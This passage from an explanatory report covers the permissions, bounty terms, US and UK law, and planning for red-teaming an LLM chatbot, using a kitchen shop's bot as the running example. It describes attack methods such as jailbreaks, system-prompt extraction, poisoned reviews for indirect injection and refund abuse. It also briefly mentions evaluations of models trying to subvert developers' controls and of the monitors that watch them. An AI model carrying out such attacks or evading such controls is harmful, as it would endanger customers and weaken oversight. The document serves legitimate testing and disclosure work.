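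OpenAI's position is less clear. Its 2024 security rules excluded anything about the content of prompts and replies unless it affected security. The 2026 safety programme accepts "vulnerabilities that expose other OpenAI proprietary information", and a researcher could argue that an unpublished system prompt is proprietary. But OpenAI does not name system prompts, and a reply that contains one may not count as a vulnerability.

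Anthropic's public rules do not mention system prompts either. If a model recited its system prompt, the output would probably fall under Anthropic's exclusion of "model content and responses". If an attacker got the prompt by breaking into a server, the break-in would be in scope whatever the prompt contained.

| Programme | Who can take part | What it pays for | Top reward | A leaked system prompt |
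|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Public | Flaws in infrastructure and code | None given in the policy text | Probably not eligible |
| Anthropic, model safety | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Outside the subject |
| OpenAI, security | Public | Conventional security flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Not eligible without a security impact (2024 rules) |
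| OpenAI, safety | Public | Hijacked agents and other abuse risks | $7,500 | Unclear |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | $50,000 | Outside the subject |
| Google, AI | Public | Rogue actions, data theft and other AI security flaws | $30,000 with multipliers | Eligible only with sensitive information (March 2025 rules) |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Public | Security flaws that affect customers | $30,000 | Typically no reward |

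These terms are consistent with OWASP's advice on system prompts. They also give the kitchen shop a rough standard for rating a tester's report, by which a leak with no further consequence is a minor finding.

### The case for paying only when someone else is harmed

Under most of these terms, harm to another user is a security bug, but unwanted text in the attacker's own chat is not. Brown and Jaycox (2024) defend this distinction most fully in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review of Google's first year of AI bounties. Google had received more than 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate for Google's bounties overall.

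Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only its author's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same one. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so removing them all may be infeasible.

They also described a problem that affects all AI reports. Google's staff sometimes could not reproduce a failure even with a well-written report and a clear video. Closely related models respond differently, and later tuning can make a problem disappear and come back. When an attack fails, the reviewer cannot tell whether the report is wrong, the reviewer made a mistake, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries. With an attack that rare, a reviewer who tries 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing.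 OpenAI's 50 per cent rule avoids most of this work but excludes unreliable attacks.

Academics and bug hunters kept telling Google that the scope was too narrow. Brown and Jaycox accepted that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and planned grants for selected researchers to study them. The grants were partly meant to help work out how to measure jailbreaks' impact and spot duplicates.

The researchers have a point, because the own-session argument assumes that only the person in the chat could be harmed. That is reasonable when a user provokes the bot into swearing at them, but not when a user obtains instructions for making a biological weapon, since the victims would be other people. OpenAI's and Anthropic's private programmes make sense only if the companies accept that a jailbreak can harm people outside the chat. Their requirement that a jailbreak be universal also solves part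 of the duplicate problem, because a method that works across a whole question set is much rarer than a phrase that happens to work once.

That leaves a large middle ground of jailbreaks that can hurt outsiders but have nothing to do with biology, such as those that produce a convincing fraud script or working malicious code. OpenAI's case-by-case clause might cover some of these, and the feedback forms accept them all. A form probably attracts less skilled effort than a $35,000 reward, though none of the companies has published a comparison.

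The line also suits a model developer better than it suits the owner of an LLM application. A customer who gets the kitchen shop's bot to insult them can post a screenshot, and the shop may lose business. The shop would want to know about this even though the customer prompted the insult and nobody broke into anything. It should decide which unwanted text matters rather than copy a developer's list of exclusions into its test plan.

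### What researchers may publish

The confidentiality terms differ more than the scopes do. Brown and Jaycox give Google's slogan as "we buy bugs, not silence". To earn a reward, a researcher must give Google time to fix a problem before publishing, but Google does not try to control what the researcher discloses or how. Brown and Jaycox also clarified the policy against circumventing safety filters. Its exceptions allow journalists, academics and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons in Google's products, although Google prefers detailed reports through its bounty site.

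OpenAI's 2024 security rules required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised its release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Anthropic's public bounty has no such target. Researchers may not reveal even that a vulnerability exists until Anthropic gives written permission, but they may report similar flaws to other companies.

The private jailbreak programme is much stricter. Participants may disclose that it exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's express permission to publish a jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed, or to reveal the questions, details of the filters or which models they tested. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely.

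Some of this secrecy is justified because a working universal jailbreak on biological threats is dangerous to publish. But the agreement also covers harmless facts, such as how many participants defeated the filters in a given month. Outsiders learn that number only if Anthropic chooses to release it, so the existence of the bounty is weak evidence that the filters work.

### Vetted access

Some developers now give selected outsiders money or access instead of paying for each flaw. Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, in July 2026. The program includes gifts to 18 university research groups on six continents, according to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The University of Washington received $25,000 for one researcher's work (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI*). The gifts are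 unrestricted, so the universities owe Microsoft no particular findings. The gifts also don't authorize attacks, and a lab that wanted to test Copilot would presumably still have to follow Microsoft's rules of engagement.

The other part of EXTRA is a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's red-teaming directly. Microsoft wants people who know languages, regions or types of attack that its own staff may not cover. For instance, a filter that catches an English insult might miss one in Tamil. The announcement does not give the specialists' pay or confidentiality terms, which would determine how independent they are.

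OpenAI's embedded assessors have much more access inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes embedded assessment as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release through external interfaces, much as bounty hunters do, and cannot see how the developer uses a model internally.

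In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Most of their subjects are only loosely related to system prompts. A six-person team will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. The work closest to red-teaming an application's filters is METR's testing of the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour. METR has already stress-tested these systems and has preliminarily agreed to assess them further.

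Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

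Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this restriction.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz welcomed the four assessments but said they fell short of that promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet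 exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The criticism is fair as a comparison with Altman's promise, but the assessors have clear advantages over bounty participants. They can examine OpenAI's own tests and training records. They can also tell the public about the limits OpenAI put on them, whereas a participant in Anthropic's jailbreak programme cannot name the model under test.

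### Using a model to test something else

Permission to attack a model is separate from permission to use it to test other systems. Suppose a security firm wants Claude to look for flaws in the kitchen shop's checkout page. Claude may refuse because the requests may look like a criminal's, even though the firm is not trying to get past Claude's restrictions. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak Red concern this kind of use. Admission to either should not be taken as permission to jailbreak the model, and the firm still needs the shop's consent to attack the checkout page.

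Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty may use their free model alias only for authorised red-teaming, so they could not use it to look for flaws in the shop's website.

A single agreement can cover both uses if one company owns the model and the target. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company then in a dispute with Anthropic over an earlier test, would use OpenAI's models to challenge OpenAI's defences. The kitchen shop cannot rely on a single agreement because it owns the checkout page but not the model.

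## Terms of service, computer-crime law and safe harbours

Someone who tests an LLM application without the right permission may lose access to the model, breach a contract, or face a lawsuit or a criminal charge. Losing access is the mildest of these and the easiest to trigger, because a developer can block an account without going to court.

### What the usage policies prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits bypassing the guardrails in the company's products without Anthropic's prior authorisation, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs (e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection)". The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

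The policy also has an exemption for authorised security testing, but a tester should not rely on it for a jailbreak. The exemption applies only to the section on breaking into computers and networks. It lets a security firm use Claude to look for flaws in the kitchen shop's checkout page if the shop agrees. The ban on jailbreaking is in the section on abuse of Anthropic's platform, where only Anthropic's authorisation counts.

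Anthropic applies the policy to the end users of products built on Claude, which would include someone typing into the shop's bot. But getting the bot to write a limerick about the sea is probably not a breach, because the ban concerns guardrails "established within our products", the instruction to stick to kitchen goods is the shop's own, and a limerick is not a harmful output. Getting the bot to explain how to make a weapon would clearly breach the policy.

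OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI defines neither phrase. A test that the shop ordered is solicited in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI may count only tests it requested itself. The second ban is not limited to unsolicited testing, so a commissioned test that gets past OpenAI's own safeguards could still breach it. OpenAI may grant exceptions case by case. Each applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions, and may require written terms.

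Google may make exceptions to its ban on circumventing safety filters, but its policy gives no procedure for requesting one. On its enforcement page, Google gives prompt injection as an example of the misuse it looks for.

The penalties are similar. Anthropic may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or end their access if it suspects a violation, though it says that triggering one of its automatic blocks does not in itself indicate a violation. A suspended tester who opens a second account commits a further breach. OpenAI and Google both accept appeals. Google notifies users of confirmed violations, and repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the whole Google account, so a tester who uses a personal account may risk more than chatbot access.

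### How a developer notices a test

Google Cloud rents out models from several developers. According to its abuse-monitoring page as of November 2026, it handles messages differently for three groups of these models.

| Models on Google Cloud | What Google may keep | For how long | Who may examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of Google's own models | Prompts, if automated classifiers detect suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Google's staff |
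| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Automated systems, and Google's staff for customers on the standard online terms |
| "Advanced AI" from other developers, including Claude Fable and GPT Astra | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Automated tools run by Google and the model's developer, and Google's staff |

Large customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default from the logging in the first row. Some developers also offer not to retain data from their advanced models, but a customer needs the developer's approval. Different terms applied to developers who used Gemini through Google's separate programming interface. Under a February 2026 copy of those terms, Google kept prompts, added context and replies for 55 days.

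Before a customer can use a model in the third group, someone with authority to bind the company must accept Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for that project. By accepting it, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and replies outside the customer's own account and check them for violations, including violations of Google's policies and of "any other contract terms such as use restrictions". For Claude models, those other terms include Anthropic's, which Google uses its monitoring to enforce. A customer who wants to use Claude Fable 5 must also let Google share the data with Anthropic.

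Suppose the kitchen shop's bot runs on Claude Fable 5 and a hired tester sends it 300 jailbreak attempts. The shop's software adds the system prompt to each one and forwards it with the shop's credentials. Google logs all 300. To a classifier, they probably look like one customer repeatedly trying to extract forbidden content, since nothing in the messages proves that the shop ordered them. Google does not discuss this case, but nothing in its description suggests that an authorised test would avoid being flagged.

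Google's staff may then ask the shop for an explanation. If the shop does not deal with the problem, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Google may suspend its access to the AI platform or to Google Cloud services. If the shop also hosts its website on Google Cloud, it could lose the website as well as the chatbot. The tester who wrote the prompts would not bear these losses. The shop should therefore ask Anthropic for authorisation first, run the test in a separate project and have someone ready to answer Google's questions. Using a separate project makes the traffic easier to explain, but the shop still needs authorisation.

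The logs also complicate confidentiality. Testers can delete their copy of a customer's address, as their rules of engagement may require, but Google and Anthropic may keep another copy for a month.

### Breach of contract

Terms of service are contracts, so a developer can take legal action over a breach as well as block an account. Individuals who accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) agree not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A June 2025 copy of OpenAI's agreement with business customers has nearly the same wording.

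Under OpenAI's terms for individuals, most disputes go to private arbitration if the two sides cannot settle them within 60 days. OpenAI can skip negotiation and arbitration and ask a court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services. To win damages, it would normally have to prove that the breach caused a loss, which would be difficult if a jailbreak produced only a rude sentence. The terms limit what OpenAI might owe a user to $100 or the past year's fees for the service, whichever is more, but set no similar limit on what a user might owe OpenAI. A business that accepts the terms also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over the business's use of the service.

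A hired tester may have no contract with the model developer. Someone who uses the shop's bot may have accepted the shop's terms but never seen Anthropic's. Anthropic says its policy applies to such people, but a court would probably want evidence that they had agreed to it. The shop agreed to the policy when it bought access to the model, so it bears most of the contractual risk unless its agreement with the testing firm shifts that risk.

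### Whether a prompt can be unauthorised access

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1984. The law makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Victims can also sue in some cases, such as when their losses exceed $5,000. The law covers practically every computer connected to the internet.

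For years, many courts held that people exceeded their authorised access if they used a website in a way its terms prohibited. Under that reading, any jailbreak that broke a usage policy could have been a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, had used his valid login to a police database to look up information he intended to sell. The court ruled 6–3 that this did not violate the CFAA, because he was entitled to access the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. A person does violate the law by getting into files, folders or databases that are closed to them, which the court described as a question of whether the "gates" are up or down.

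*Van Buren* seems to settle the matter in testers' favour, and some legal scholars read it that way. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), misusing a site to which you have lawful access does not violate the CFAA after the ruling. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) finds that the ruling eased researchers' worries but did not remove them. It repeats guidance from Park and Albert that researchers do not violate the CFAA if everything they access is public or open to credentials issued to them.

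In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar are much less sure that this protects someone who attacks a language model. They start with the easy case of a person who has no right to use the application and gets past a login to reach it. Because the gate is down, obtaining any information through a prompt injection is a violation. Permission obtained beforehand removes the problem, but good intentions are no defence, because the law requires only that the person meant to access the computer without authorisation.

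The law is hardest to apply when the tester is allowed to use the chatbot, as anyone is on the shop's website. Whether that tester exceeds authorised access depends on whether an LLM application has separate "areas", some of them closed to users. The Supreme Court's examples came from ordinary computers, and it did not explain how to divide a language model into areas. The input box and the system prompt might be separate areas, or they might be part of the same one.

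Albert and colleagues read the ruling as supporting two answers. In some passages, the court wrote of "entering" a closed part of the system, which a tester who only types messages never does. Albert and colleagues compare this tester to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret, which may be wrong but is not breaking in. In other passages, the court wrote of obtaining information from areas that are "off limits", without mentioning entry. If a safety filter or an instruction can put information off limits, a tester who extracts it has exceeded authorised access.

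They conclude that "a reasonable case can be made" that prompt injection violates the CFAA, even in good-faith testing, though courts could read the law more narrowly. They also explore a free-speech defence, since a prompt is usually ordinary language. Kilovaty (2024) also warned in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that some forms of prompt injection may violate federal law.

The narrower reading fits the technology better, at least for system prompts. The system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so it is hard to identify an access barrier between them that a tester could bypass. The comparison with SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers unauthorised and illegal, is also imperfect. SQL injection typically reaches a database that the visitor had no permission to query, whereas a tester who extracts a system prompt gets text that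 the application had already put into the conversation.

The argument is much weaker for other people's data. If a tester without permission gets the shop's bot to fetch a stranger's order, the record comes from a database that was closed to the tester, which is close to the Supreme Court's own examples. It may not help the tester that the bot fetched the record. Leaks between accounts like this probably carry the most risk under this part of the CFAA. Getting the bot to produce a forbidden joke or swear word probably carries the least, because the model generates the text and the tester doesn't take it from any area of the computer.

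Another part of the CFAA prohibits sending a command that intentionally damages a computer. Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and courts generally do not count the disclosure of information as damage. Albert and colleagues therefore think that extracting a system prompt or training data is unlikely to qualify. A prompt that made the bot delete orders could qualify.

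Indirect prompt injection makes it unclear who accessed the computer. Suppose an attacker puts instructions in a product review, and a customer's question makes the chatbot read it. The customer caused the access but did not intend any harm, and the attacker may never have opened the chatbot. Albert and colleagues think this would limit liability for the access itself.

### Lawsuits over prompt injection

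In early 2024, OpenAI argued in a New York court that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts", as Albert and colleagues recount. OpenAI made this argument when it asked the court to dismiss the newspaper's copyright suit, and it was not suing under the CFAA.

In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence (2025) sued its rival Pathway Medical and one of Pathway's founders, accusing them of dozens of prompt injection attacks. It alleged that they had used false pretences to get into its platform and wanted its proprietary information for a copycat product. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Pathway Medical argued, among other things, that OpenEvidence had not stated a valid CFAA claim. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, Pathway also said its app was older than OpenEvidence's and accused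 OpenEvidence of opening accounts under false pretences to run its own comparisons.

In June 2025, OpenEvidence filed similar suits against two more companies, Doximity and Veracity Health. Its claims against Doximity involved trade secret and copyright law as well as the CFAA. OpenEvidence's lead lawyer, Stephen Broome, argued that existing legal principles applied to these new facts because the law already protected the underlying code.

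The cases ended without a final judgment on these questions. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 after Doximity bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025), and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. It settled with Veracity soon afterwards (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity, which had by then sued each other, settled in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

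All three defendants were competitors that OpenEvidence accused of seeking a commercial advantage, so the suits are poor evidence of how a company would treat an academic or a hired tester. But they show that system-prompt extraction and similar attacks can lead to expensive litigation, even though many bug bounties pay nothing for a leaked prompt. A trade-secret claim does not depend on how a court reads *Van Buren*.

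### Prosecutors, copyright and British law

In May 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. This removes much of the criminal risk for an honest tester, but Albert and colleagues point out that it is only a departmental policy and "could change tomorrow". The policy also does not stop a company from suing, and it concerns research into security flaws, which may not include testing whether a chatbot gives biased or offensive answers.

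The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have one. AI researchers asked for an exemption covering tests for bias and other harmful behaviour, but the government refused in October 2024. The office found that the researchers' main obstacles were blocked accounts and terms of service, which an exemption would not remove. This suggests that ordinary prompting may not violate the Act, though developers can still impose their own penalties.

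The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no specific defence for good-faith security research. Access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent for access "of the kind in question" from someone entitled to control it. Because this definition depends more on consent than on whether access is blocked, a British court might give the owner's wishes more weight than an American court would after *Van Buren*. Security companies have campaigned for a defence for years. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain limits. A defence written for vulnerabilities could raise the same doubt as the American policy about whether it covers offensive or biased answers.

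### The case for a safe harbour

Because the law is uncertain, researchers have asked AI companies for protection. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 other AI experts published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 350 people signed an open letter with similar demands. They wanted developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour).

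Their main argument is that strict terms deter legitimate researchers rather than criminals. A university researcher may drop a project because of career risks or objections from the legal department, while a criminal who wants a fraud script will ignore the usage policy. Developers run access programmes for selected researchers, but this lets them choose who examines their own systems.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), again with Longpre as lead author, followed the model of software security in calling for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer. A shared system would help because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) instead asks researchers to report separately to each company.

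A safe harbour could protect people who misuse a model, since anyone caught extracting dangerous instructions could claim to be a researcher. This is a bigger problem for AI than for ordinary software. A tester who proves that a database leaks can delete the records, but a person who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon keeps that knowledge, whatever their motive. The developer sees only the prompts, which may look the same whether they come from a researcher or from someone who intends harm.

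This objection applies mostly to the technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend accounts, which has to work while the conversation is still going on. A promise not to sue can depend on how the person behaved, including whether they reported the flaw and kept the output private, because the company can judge that afterwards. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, and that someone outside the company should review disputed suspensions. Vetting first seems right for the most dangerous subjects, and the private biology bounties already work that way.

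Anthropic's safe harbour covers technical flaws, such as SQL injection, in systems that Anthropic controls, but the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The safe harbour applies only if Anthropic decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic's public bounty rules repeat that condition.

Anthropic still invites people to email it jailbreaks, but anyone who found one without authorisation would be sending evidence that they breached its usage policy. Anthropic may not want to punish them, but its disclosure policy does not promise them immunity. OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules were more generous because their safe harbour extended to research into model issues.

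### HackerOne's two safe harbours

HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, offers its clients two standard safe harbours. The older Gold Standard Safe Harbor covers research on conventional websites, software and infrastructure, and HackerOne turns it on by default for new programmes. The newer AI Research Safe Harbor covers testing a model's behaviour and robustness, and looking for unintended outputs and ways to bypass its safety measures. Programme owners have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, and they can adopt either one without the other.

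HackerOne added the second promise because the first relies on a definition of good-faith security research as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". A tester who gets the shop's bot to insult a customer may have found neither, and could reasonably doubt that the first promise applied. HackerOne wanted to protect good-faith AI research "even if it does not constitute traditional security research". It lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* among the recommendations it followed.

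Adopting either safe harbour does not change which systems a programme covers. If the kitchen shop's bounty lists its checkout page but not its chatbot, adopting the AI safe harbour does not authorise anyone to attack the chatbot. The shop would have to add the chatbot to the list, and it could not add the underlying model, which belongs to someone else.

HackerOne's standard is stricter on companies than Anthropic's text. Under it, an organisation should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the organisation and the researcher disagree, both should look to common practice. The organisation also may not withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne argues that organisations benefit too, because some privacy laws treat authorised access differently from a reportable data breach.

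It is less clear how many organisations have adopted the AI safe harbour. HackerOne names General Motors and Britain's defence ministry among the organisations with a safe harbour, but it does not say that any of them has adopted the AI version. Programmes that have adopted it show a badge on their page, so a tester can check before starting.

The wording of a safe harbour affects how much it protects researchers. Anthropic promises not to take legal action, which binds Anthropic but leaves open whether the access was authorised. Under HackerOne's model safe harbour, the organisation also states that the research is authorised. Neither text binds a prosecutor, but a prosecutor charging someone with unauthorised access must prove that the access was unauthorised, which would be very difficult if the system's owner had publicly said it was allowed.

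The two safe harbours cover only what the owner controls. Even if the shop adopts both and a tester then jailbreaks its bot, Anthropic can suspend the shop's access to Claude, and the cloud host can enforce its own testing rules. A customer whose order details leaked during the test can also complain to a privacy regulator.

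## How an LLM engagement is planned and how it differs from a cloud penetration test

Once the kitchen shop knows whose permission it needs, it has to decide what the testers will try, how many times they will try it, and which results would count as a failure. OWASP has published the most detailed advice, and Microsoft, NIST and several industry groups also offer some. The advice describes intended practice but gives very little evidence of results. For example, OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) outlines how five influential AI organisations test their systems, but gives no figures for how many flaws any of them found or fixed.

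### What could go wrong

Planning starts with a threat model, an account of who might attack a system, what they would want and how they might get it. OWASP borrows four questions for this: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? One of the scoping questions in Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), which the Cloud Security Alliance republished, is what the worst outcome could be.

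For the kitchen shop, the worst outcomes are probably that someone drains money through the refund function or reads strangers' addresses. The bot might also tell a customer that a kettle with a frayed cord is safe to use. A screenshot of it swearing would be embarrassing but less damaging. Testers can turn each risk into a goal they either reach or fail to reach, such as "get a refund of more than £20 paid to a test account", whereas "see whether the bot is secure" is too vague to test.

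An ordinary customer could ask about the frayed cord in good faith, with no attacker involved. When Microsoft red-teamed its new Bing, it looked at what regular users might trigger as well as what an adversary could. OWASP describes a test of a carmaker's Japanese chatbot in which the testers asked about legal blood alcohol limits without trying to trick it. When they asked in English, the bot gave the limits of English-speaking countries, which were wrong for Japan. STRIDE, a common checklist for threat-modelling ordinary software, leaves out many harms of this sort, so a security firm that relies on it alone could miss them.

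### What to include, and whom to hire

OWASP divides the work into four layers: the model itself, the implementation (system prompt, filters and retrieved documents), the surrounding system of servers and connections, and what happens at run time, when people and other software act on the output. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* divides it slightly differently, into application, model, infrastructure and data.

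How much of this the shop needs depends on where its model comes from. According to Schellman, a company that rents a model from an established developer can let the developer secure its own servers, but the company must still protect its access keys, control how replies appear on its pages, and monitor use so that nobody runs up a huge bill. A company that trained or fine-tuned a model (trained it further on its own data) should also have testers check whether the training data leaks. The kitchen shop did neither, so it can skip that check.

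Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* suggests testing the base model with its safety system in place, then the application, before and after the owner adds protections. Comparing the two runs indicates what the protections contribute. For a small shop, testing the model alone seems hardly worthwhile, because the shop can't retrain the model and this part of the job is the most likely to need the developer's agreement.

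The refund function also makes the bot an agent, the type of system covered by the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). For agents, OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends agreeing on minimum coverage before the test and reporting anything left out as a finding. If the testers never tried the bot's email channel, they should state that in the report so the shop doesn't assume the channel is safe.

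Microsoft suggests recruiting people who think like attackers, ordinary users who had no part in building the product, and experts in its field. For the kitchen shop, the expert might be an electrician. Judging a security firm is harder. CREST, a non-profit that accredits such firms, launched an accreditation for testing AI systems in August 2026. According to Tarre's *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (2026), it covers the whole system, from system instructions and data sources to the software that acts on the output. CREST assesses a firm's staff, methods and tools, and the evidence behind its conclusions. Firms outside CREST can also apply, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

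A buyer could easily confuse this with another CREST scheme, which Simpson (2026) announced in July. That scheme covers how firms use AI in their own penetration tests, so a firm could pass it without ever having attacked a chatbot. The accreditation for testing AI is only a few months old, so a good firm may not have it yet. In the meantime, the shop could use OWASP's criteria for comparing vendors and tools.

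### Permission, accounts and invented data

The older guidance from Scarfone and colleagues still works for the paperwork. They advised outside testers to keep a signed copy of the assessment plan and suggested a one- or two-page memo to show anyone who challenged them. They also noted that outside testers may have to pay for damage they cause.

Microsoft's page on penetration testing in Azure refers customers who want to red-team AI to the planning guide for LLMs. That guide mostly covers harmful output and has no rules on legal permission, dummy accounts or when to stop. The shop therefore needs the conventional document as well as the AI one.

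Scarfone and colleagues recommended a separate account for each tester when a test needs administrator access, so that the organisation can watch the accounts and close them afterwards. Separate accounts also suit a chatbot test, so each tester at the kitchen shop gets two dummy customer accounts with invented names, addresses and orders. Putting a unique nonsense string in every record helps testers tell a leak from an invented address. If the string from one account turns up in a chat on the other, the bot has leaked a record. Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained* describes a similar check for training data, in which such tokens in the output prove a leak.

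The choice between the live bot and a copy is harder. OWASP wants the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration to match those in production, and Microsoft prefers the real user interface where possible, because it is closest to actual use. But an attack on the live bot could trigger real refunds. The shop can run its refund and data tests on a copy connected to the payment company's test mode, if there is one, and repeat the harmless tests on the live page. The shop then has to keep the copy up to date, because it learns little about today's system prompt by testing last month's.

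### Rules of engagement for the kitchen shop

OWASP's headings for rules of engagement include approved tools, escalation, data handling, rollback, content restrictions and permission from the people affected. A draft for the shop could be quite short:

| What may be tested | Who must agree | Off limits | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic limits and system prompt, through the chat page | The shop; the model developer, if its terms require it | Publishing the prompt | A reply contains a working password or access key |
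| Content: swearing, insults, unsafe advice about appliances | The shop and the model developer | Weapons, and anything else the developer bans for everyone | The bot gives dangerous detail on a banned subject |
| Order lookup, between dummy accounts | The shop, within the cloud host's rules | Real customers' accounts and orders | Any real customer's details appear |
| Refund function, on the copy | The shop and the payment company | Live payments | Real money moves |
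| Hidden instructions in test reviews and emails, on the copy | The shop, and the email provider if its service carries them | The review database that the live bot searches | A real customer's chat picks up a test review |

The shop would add dates, a limit on messages per minute, and the phone number of someone who can switch the bot off. It should also decide who may restart the test. After the test stops, the testers should save only what they need to explain the event, ring that person and wait.

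Most of the limits protect people outside the agreement, including the one in the last row, which is easy to overlook. A tester who posts a review containing malicious instructions on the live site can't control whose chat retrieves it, so a test of indirect injection could affect a customer asking about kettles. Weapons questions, by contrast, are banned because the shop has no use for the answers and no authority to permit the attempt.

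### Probing by hand and by machine

Before attacking, the testers should check that the controls work under normal use. OWASP notes that without this baseline, testers can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. At the shop, they would confirm that a £20 refund goes through and that a £25 refund doesn't.

Microsoft advises starting with a round of open-ended manual testing before measuring anything systematically. A tester might notice, for example, that the bot becomes oddly generous with customers who mention a bereavement, which a prepared list would miss. Testers record anything troubling, and the team turns their notes into a list of harms that later rounds test and extend.

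Software can then repeat attacks in bulk. In OWASP's procedure, the testers start with a published collection of attacks, grouped by class, and remove any whose success the owner would accept. If the shop doesn't mind limericks, for example, it shouldn't pay to test for them. The testers adapt the remaining attacks to the application and pair each with a way of detecting success. A detector for refunds should check the payment records. A person or another model usually has to judge whether a reply is offensive or misleading.

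Each class of attack needs separate runs. An application that resists single messages may still fail in a long conversation, and OWASP warns that one result does not predict the other. Indirect injection has to arrive by the route a real attacker would use. To test whether a poisoned review can mislead the bot, a tester should submit it through the shop's normal review process, check whether the search finds it, and only then look at what the model does. Otherwise a clean result could just mean that the search never retrieved the review. Testers should also reword failed attacks, because a filter may have recognised only one version.

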